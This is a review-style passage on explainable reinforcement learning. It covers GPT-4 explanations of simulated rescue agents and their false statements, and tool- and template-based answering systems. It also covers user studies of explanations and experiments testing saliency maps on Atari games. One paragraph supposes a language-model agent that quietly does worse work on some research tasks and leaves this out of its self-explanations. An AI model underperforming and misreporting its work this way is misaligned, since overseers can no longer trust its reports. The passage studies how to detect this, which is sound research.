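Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) show how badly this can go in *Understanding Your Agent*. They simulated a rescue team on a grid of 20 rooms, with an engineer to clear rubble and a medic to treat victims. The agents followed known strategies, so the researchers could tell whether an explanation was right. One strategy was to deal with rubble and victims as soon as the agents found them, and another was to explore every room first. In some situations, both strategies led to the same move, such as going east.

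The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain 20 such moves by agents that were exploring. It identified the strategy in none of them. It assumed that the agents were heading for rubble or victims, as most people would expect of a rescue team. Adding examples of the agents' earlier moves to the prompt didn't help.

A decision tree trained to imitate the policy did help. For each move, the program follows the tree from the top to the action, turns the tests along that path into text and adds them to the prompt. When an engineer is exploring, the tests only check which rooms the team has explored, so the language model can infer that the engineer isn't looking for rubble. With the path in the prompt, GPT-4 named the right strategy for 90% of these moves.

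The path also reduced inventions, meaning false statements or faulty reasoning. Depending on the strategy and the situation, they appeared in 0% to 15% of explanations written with the path and in 12% to 60% of those written with no information about the agent's behaviour. Examples of earlier moves sometimes led to more inventions than no information at all. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations were more cautious when it had little information.

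Users can't be relied on to catch the inventions that remain. In a later version of the work, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 29 people marked anything they thought was false or illogical in the explanations. Their marks had no significant relation to where the inventions were. This may be partly because users and the language model can make the same mistakes. In the 2023 tests, participants often wrongly expected the agents to start rescuing at once, and GPT-4 made the same mistake. Users have little reason to doubt an answer that matches what they already expect.

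The decision path only partly solves the problem, because the tree only imitates the policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tree may not match the agent's real decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. That is reasonable for someone who wants to predict the next move, but an engineer looking for a fault needs a closer match, since the fault may lie in the few states where the tree and the policy disagree. The agents in these tests also followed simple rules written by hand, which a tree can probably copy more easily than the behavior of a trained network.

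Follow-up questions are riskier still. In a sample conversation from Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, a medic walks towards an unexplored room, and the user asks why it ignored a victim in another room. GPT-4 answers that the observation might have missed the victim, or that the medic might have left the victim out of its decision, which could be a flaw. Both explanations are sensible, but nobody tested either. Checking the log would show whether the medic's observation included the victim, and running the policy with the victim removed would show whether the victim affected what the medic did.

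Yet people want to ask follow-up questions when an agent surprises them. In the tests for *Understanding Your Agent*, ten participants could chat with GPT-4 about the agents for five minutes at a time. They found this helpful when the agents were exploring, which the participants hadn't expected, but not when the agents went straight to the rescue. People therefore most want free conversation in situations where the language model's own expectations are least reliable.

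### Sending the question to a tool

An alternative is to use the language model only to choose how to find the answer. *TalkToAgent* does this for an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. One language model reads the question and picks a tool to show which measurements influenced an action most, what rewards the agent expects and when, or what would happen if the agent acted differently. A second language model explains the resulting charts.

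The "what if" tools go beyond swapping a single action. A user can ask why the agent isn't more conservative, for example. The system translates "conservative" into a number α between 0 and 1 and smooths the agent's actions:

new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

Suppose a pump has been running at 2 volts and the agent switches it to 4. With α = 0.3, the conservative version raises the voltage to 2.6, then 3.02, and so on towards 4. A simulation shows how this would affect the water levels.

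The user can also propose a completely different controller, such as one that only switches the pumps on and off. A language model then writes the program for it, another checks whether the result does what the user asked, and a third suggests corrections. The system makes up to ten attempts. In tests with ten such requests, suggesting corrections clearly reduced the number of failures. Without this step, the system often kept making the same error. The check matters because a language model can write a working controller that isn't the one the user described, and the user would then get a correct simulation of the wrong controller. But the checker is also a language model and can make mistakes.

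On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 picked the right tool 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples, and 96.6% without them. For the smallest model tested, the figures were 88.7% and 85.0%. Most errors were on requests like "keep the same action", which more than one tool could handle. The researchers generated the questions themselves to suit the tools, so ordinary users' questions would probably be harder. No tool describes the policy as a whole, so the system can't answer "When do you run pump 1 at full power?"

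These percentages measure whether the question reached the right tool, not whether the answer was true. The researchers judged the written explanations only by examples and did not count made-up claims. In one example, the level in the first tank briefly moved the wrong way, and a user asked what would have happened if the agent had done the opposite. In the simulation, this prevented the problem in the first tank but made it worse in the second. An answer like this is much safer than a guess because the user can check the text against the charts, which contain the main finding.

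The same arrangement can also work for programs that plan instead of learning. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use several language models as the interface to a method that explains conflicts between a user's goals. Their design doesn't depend on that method, so an engineer could substitute another.

### Leaving the answer to a template

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, restrict the language model further, using it only to turn the user's question into a query for a database of the agent's logged decisions. A separate program groups the matching states and keeps the conditions that occur often. A template then puts these conditions into a sentence. The researchers also tried three language models for this last step, but the models left out some information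 and made mistakes in describing the data.

One test used simulated agents that tilt the antennas of seven mobile-phone base stations. If a user asks when an agent tilts its antenna up, the answer lists combinations of interference, signal strength, data speed and current tilt, and how common each one is. The first combination covers 19.31% of cases. The answer is clumsy to read, but every part of it comes from the log.

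To measure how well such answers describe an agent, Terra and colleagues turned them into rules and compared the rules' choices with the logged actions. Across the antennas and three standard test tasks, the best settings matched about 80% of actions. The researchers used the same log to write and test the explanations, so the match may be lower in new situations. The other systems lack a measure like this. It gives users some idea of how far to trust an answer, and it doesn't depend on anyone finding the answer convincing.

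This approach is less flexible because the database can show when an agent did something, but not what would have happened otherwise. A "why" question therefore still needs a simulator or another explanation method. Where a simulator exists, a template could also report the simulator's results, such as "Without vehicle 1, the car stays in its lane." The language model would then interpret the question and choose the test, but could not add a reason of its own.

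### Agents that can answer for themselves

Some agents are themselves language models trained partly by reinforcement learning, so a user can ask them why they did something. But the answer is also behaviour shaped by training, not a record of what caused the action. Suppose a model does worse work when a task is presented as one kind of research rather than another, and doesn't mention this. If a user asks about the work, the model's answer may also omit this. Giving the model matching tasks that differ only in presentation would reveal the difference in quality, regardless of how it answered. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes building such comparisons into training. A program changes something in the prompt and checks whether the model's decision changes. It then rewards the model for mentioning the change if it affected the decision and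 for leaving it out if it didn't. This ties the model's explanation to an experiment, much as AXIS does for cars. But a model that learns to report one kind of influence may not report others, so the proposal includes tests on kinds of change not used in training.

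## Do the answers help people, and are they true of the agents?

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict an agent, ask people whether they like the explanation, or check whether it gives the agent's real reason for acting. An explanation can do well on the first two and still be false. Suppose the warehouse robot waits when the warning lamp is lit, which normally happens when a human is nearby. Workers who read "I wait when a human is nearby" will predict the robot correctly until the bulb fails, and they will probably find the sentence clear and reassuring. But the explanation gives the wrong reason, and once the bulb fails, the robot may drive into a worker who relies on it.

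Most methods have not had even the first of these checks. In their 2022 survey, Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 12 of 49 papers on explaining single agents. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that a longer version of the survey found them in 16 of 74 papers (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). Milani and colleagues also criticize some studies for measuring only whether people believe an explanation is useful, not whether it is. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the field has no agreed way to measure explainability.

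### The user studies side by side

The table compares the main user studies of causal answers, reward bars and answers about teams.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | What improved | What did not clearly improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 online workers | Causal answers against no explanation | Predicting the next action | Trust |
| Distal explanations, by the same researchers | 90 people | Distal answers against causal ones | Choosing the next step in a shared task | Predicting the agent in a fight or a rescue |
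| Anderson and colleagues | 124 people at a university, untrained in AI | Reward bars and saliency maps against no explanation | Describing how the agent decides | Predicting the next action |
| Septon and colleagues | 127 and 159 people | Reward bars against none | Judging the agent's priorities | Judging them when a summary was added to the bars |
| Amitai and colleagues | 115 and 49 people | Bars with videos against either alone | Judging the agent's priorities | Confidence, satisfaction |
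| Boggess and colleagues, 2022, summaries | 116 people from university mailing lists | Chart against animation | Answering questions, rated completeness | The other six ratings, including trust |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2022, answers | The same 116 people | Filtered answers against unfiltered ones | Answering questions, all seven ratings | Nothing |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2023 | 88 people from university mailing lists | Explaining every failure in a plan against only the first | Judging new plans, four of seven ratings (though the published statistics clearly support only two) | Trust, reliability, completeness |
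| Boggess and colleagues, 2025, summaries | 20 people from university mailing lists | Joint summary against separate graphs | Answering questions, rated completeness | The other six ratings, including trust |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2025, answers | 21 people from university mailing lists | Answers with "may" against merged single-agent answers | Answering questions, all seven ratings | Nothing |

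In every study, people did better on at least one task that had right and wrong answers. Trust ratings rose significantly in two of six comparisons. In those two, all the other ratings rose too, so participants may have been expressing general approval of the text.

Zhang and colleagues report that the eight experienced players who tried *CausalXRL* gave its explanations of single decisions average trust ratings above 4, where 4 means "somewhat agree". Without ratings from before the players saw the explanations, it isn't clear how much the explanations changed their trust.

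### What a rating measures

Many of these ratings go back to *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), in which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues distinguish the goodness of an explanation from people's satisfaction with it. Independent judges can assess goodness with a checklist, without using the system. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system after it has been explained to them. Boggess and colleagues call their seven ratings "explanation goodness metrics", but they collected them from participants who had just used the explanations, so the ratings measure satisfaction by the 2018 definitions.

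The wording of the survey questions matters most for trust. Participants in the 2023 study rated their agreement with the statement "The explanations let me know how trustworthy the robots are for completing the mission." This statement is about the explanations, so someone who had learned from them that the robots would fail the mission should have agreed strongly. Madumal and colleagues, who also report their result as "trust", had people rate whether the agent itself seemed predictable, reliable and safe.

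*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where trust is justified. None of the comparisons in the table tested whether explanations do this. A study could test it by explaining a competent agent and a faulty one in the same way. Good explanations should raise trust in the competent agent and lower it in the faulty one, so the average across both might not change.

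### Feeling informed without being informed

Towers and colleagues tested whether people's ratings match what they have learned. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One agent earned points for eating dots and another for eating energy pills and ghosts. The third earned points for staying alive, and the last lost points for every moment it survived, so it learned to die quickly. The 100 participants, recruited online, saw a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's decision and picked which of the four goals the agent had, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

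| Explanation | Correct goals | Rated understanding (1–5) | Rated ease (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| The next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 |

People felt they understood the agent almost as well from a sentence naming its next action as from the video, but with the sentence their accuracy in identifying its goal was close to chance. The forecast of rewards got the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy. That accuracy came mostly from the agent whose goal was to die, which people could identify by the minus sign because no other agent had negative rewards. With the same forecast, they identified the other three goals only about 30% of the time.

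Confidence was an equally poor guide to accuracy. With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers and got 24% of those right. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people consistently misread the maps because the parts of the picture they think matter for a given goal differ from those the network uses. Accuracy generally rose with confidence only when people saw the video.

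Each person in the study answered only four questions per explanation, and some said the task or the explanations confused them. The study also had no group without explanations, although the sentence naming the next action was close to no explanation. Still, the results give good reason not to treat satisfaction ratings as evidence that people have understood an agent.

### Answering with the text in view

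Test scores can mislead too, depending on the questions. A sample question from the 2022 study of rescue robots was, "Based on the explanation, does robot III rescue victim A in the above map?" According to the explanation, which was still on the screen, robot III rescues the victim when it and one of the other two robots both detect the victim. A participant only has to check the map for two robots next to the victim. The explanation also stayed on the screen in the 2023 and 2025 studies, and participants in all three studies earned a bonus for correct answers.

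A good score on such a question shows that people can read the sentence and apply it. They could score just as well if the researchers had made up the robots and never trained a policy. The score is evidence that people understand the agents only if someone has separately checked that the sentence is true of those agents.

Madumal and colleagues set a harder test by asking participants to make predictions about new clips after seeing the explanations. Half of the new clips could be explained by a causal chain that participants had already seen, with different numbers. The other half required them to combine chains from different clips, and they did slightly worse on these. This design at least tests what participants remember and can extend to new situations.

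Boggess and colleagues also decided in advance which questions to put to the robots, so their studies can't show whether people would think of a useful question, or whether the system could answer the questions they did think of. This matters because most questions people ask about agents are not "why" questions.

Both choices are defensible. Predicting a new case is a widely accepted test of understanding. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define interpretability as presenting a model's decisions so that people can ultimately predict its behaviour. With fixed questions, everyone sees the same explanations, as Boggess and colleagues point out, so one group can't score higher because it asked better questions. Keeping the text in view is also realistic for a rescue operator, who would have the answer on a screen while deciding what to do.

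That defence works for finding out which of two texts is easier to use, but not whether they are true. Researchers can also keep conditions comparable without fixing the questions. Madumal and colleagues prepared all the answers in advance but let participants choose which action to ask about. Among participants who got the standard causal answers, those who asked more questions did not score significantly higher.

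*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares several other tests. Having participants predict the agent's next action is easy to score, but they may guess it without help, and their answers reveal little about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach its goal. This test also rules out explanations that mention the next action. Having participants name the agent's overall goal avoids these problems but requires several agents trained on different rewards. In another test, participants say which change to the situation would make the agent act differently. In the paper's example, a soldier guards a farmer from skeletons, and participants would have to work out that moving the farmer closer frees the soldier to attack.

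That last test especially suits "why not" answers, because researchers can make the change and run the policy to get the correct answer. People who had learned a false reason would fail the test. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend always including a group that gets no explanation, which the studies of robot teams lacked.

### Counting matches and mistakes

Researchers can check faithfulness without human participants. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of standard tests for explanation methods, leaves them out because people tend to favour simple explanations and may reward persuasiveness. It measures fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches the model, and stability, which generally means that similar situations get similar explanations.

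The most common check on fidelity is the share of actions on which the explanation and the policy agree. The methods in earlier sections range from just under 30% for the logical rules learned from warehouse robots to 99% for the decision tree in PolicyExplainer. A single percentage can hide important mistakes, however. Suppose an engineer runs the warehouse robot in 1,000 situations to check the sentence "I wait when a human is nearby":

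| | Robot waits | Robot does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| Human nearby | 90 | 10 |
| No human nearby | 30 | 870 |

The sentence matches the robot's behaviour in 960 of the 1,000 situations, or 96%, but "I never wait" would match it in 88%. It is more useful to count the two kinds of mistake separately. There are 10 false positives, in which the sentence implies that the robot waits but it doesn't. These matter to a worker on the floor, because the robot keeps moving in one encounter out of ten. The other 30 mistakes are false negatives, in which the robot waits although the sentence gives no reason to expect it. They make up a quarter of all the waiting, so a manager who wants to know why deliveries are late needs to know about them.

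Counts like these would also expose the weakness of "when" answers about centrally controlled teams, which can be based on a single rescue. If the robot carried out one rescue in 100 visits to a situation, the answer would produce 99 false positives. Printing both counts next to each answer would take little work. For a fair test, the engineer should take them from runs that the program did not use to write the answer.

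But even perfect counts wouldn't reveal that the robot responds to the lamp, as long as the bulb never failed during the test.

### Changing the game to test the explanation

To test whether a stated reason is the real one, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) did this for saliency maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They first reviewed how other researchers had used the maps and found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

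They then tested three such explanations on two Atari games, using versions that let them move objects and change the score. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball destroy bricks from behind. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the whole wall moves sideways. Instead, it grew weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the pattern.

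This is strong evidence that the map does not simply mark "the tunnel", but weaker evidence about what the agent aims at, because the experiment measured the highlights and not where the agent sent the ball.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pacman, where the map highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less, usually because it died early, so the score did affect its play, consistent with the map. But the map highlighted the score almost equally whether the agent played well or badly, so it didn't show how the score affected play.

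The third explanation was that the agent watches for enemies close to it, since nearby enemies seemed to light up more. An enemy's distance had no consistent relation to how strongly it was highlighted over 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference either. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them.

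A program typically makes such a map by blurring or covering part of the picture and measuring how much the network's output changes. This is part of the problem, because the altered pictures could never occur in the game, and the network's response to them may be a poor guide to how it plays normally. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game itself, so the network always received a picture the game could produce.

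Changing one part of the situation can also change others. When an engineer tests the warehouse robot by sending in a colleague, the lamp also switches on, so the robot waits and the false explanation seems correct. The engineer has to change the lamp and the person separately, which is easiest in a simulator.

Atrey and colleagues also warn that their method would not work well for repeated changes to an agent with memory, because earlier changes can affect how it responds to later ones. Each test of such an agent would have to start from a fresh copy with the same history, and in a team the other agents would have to be copied in the same way.
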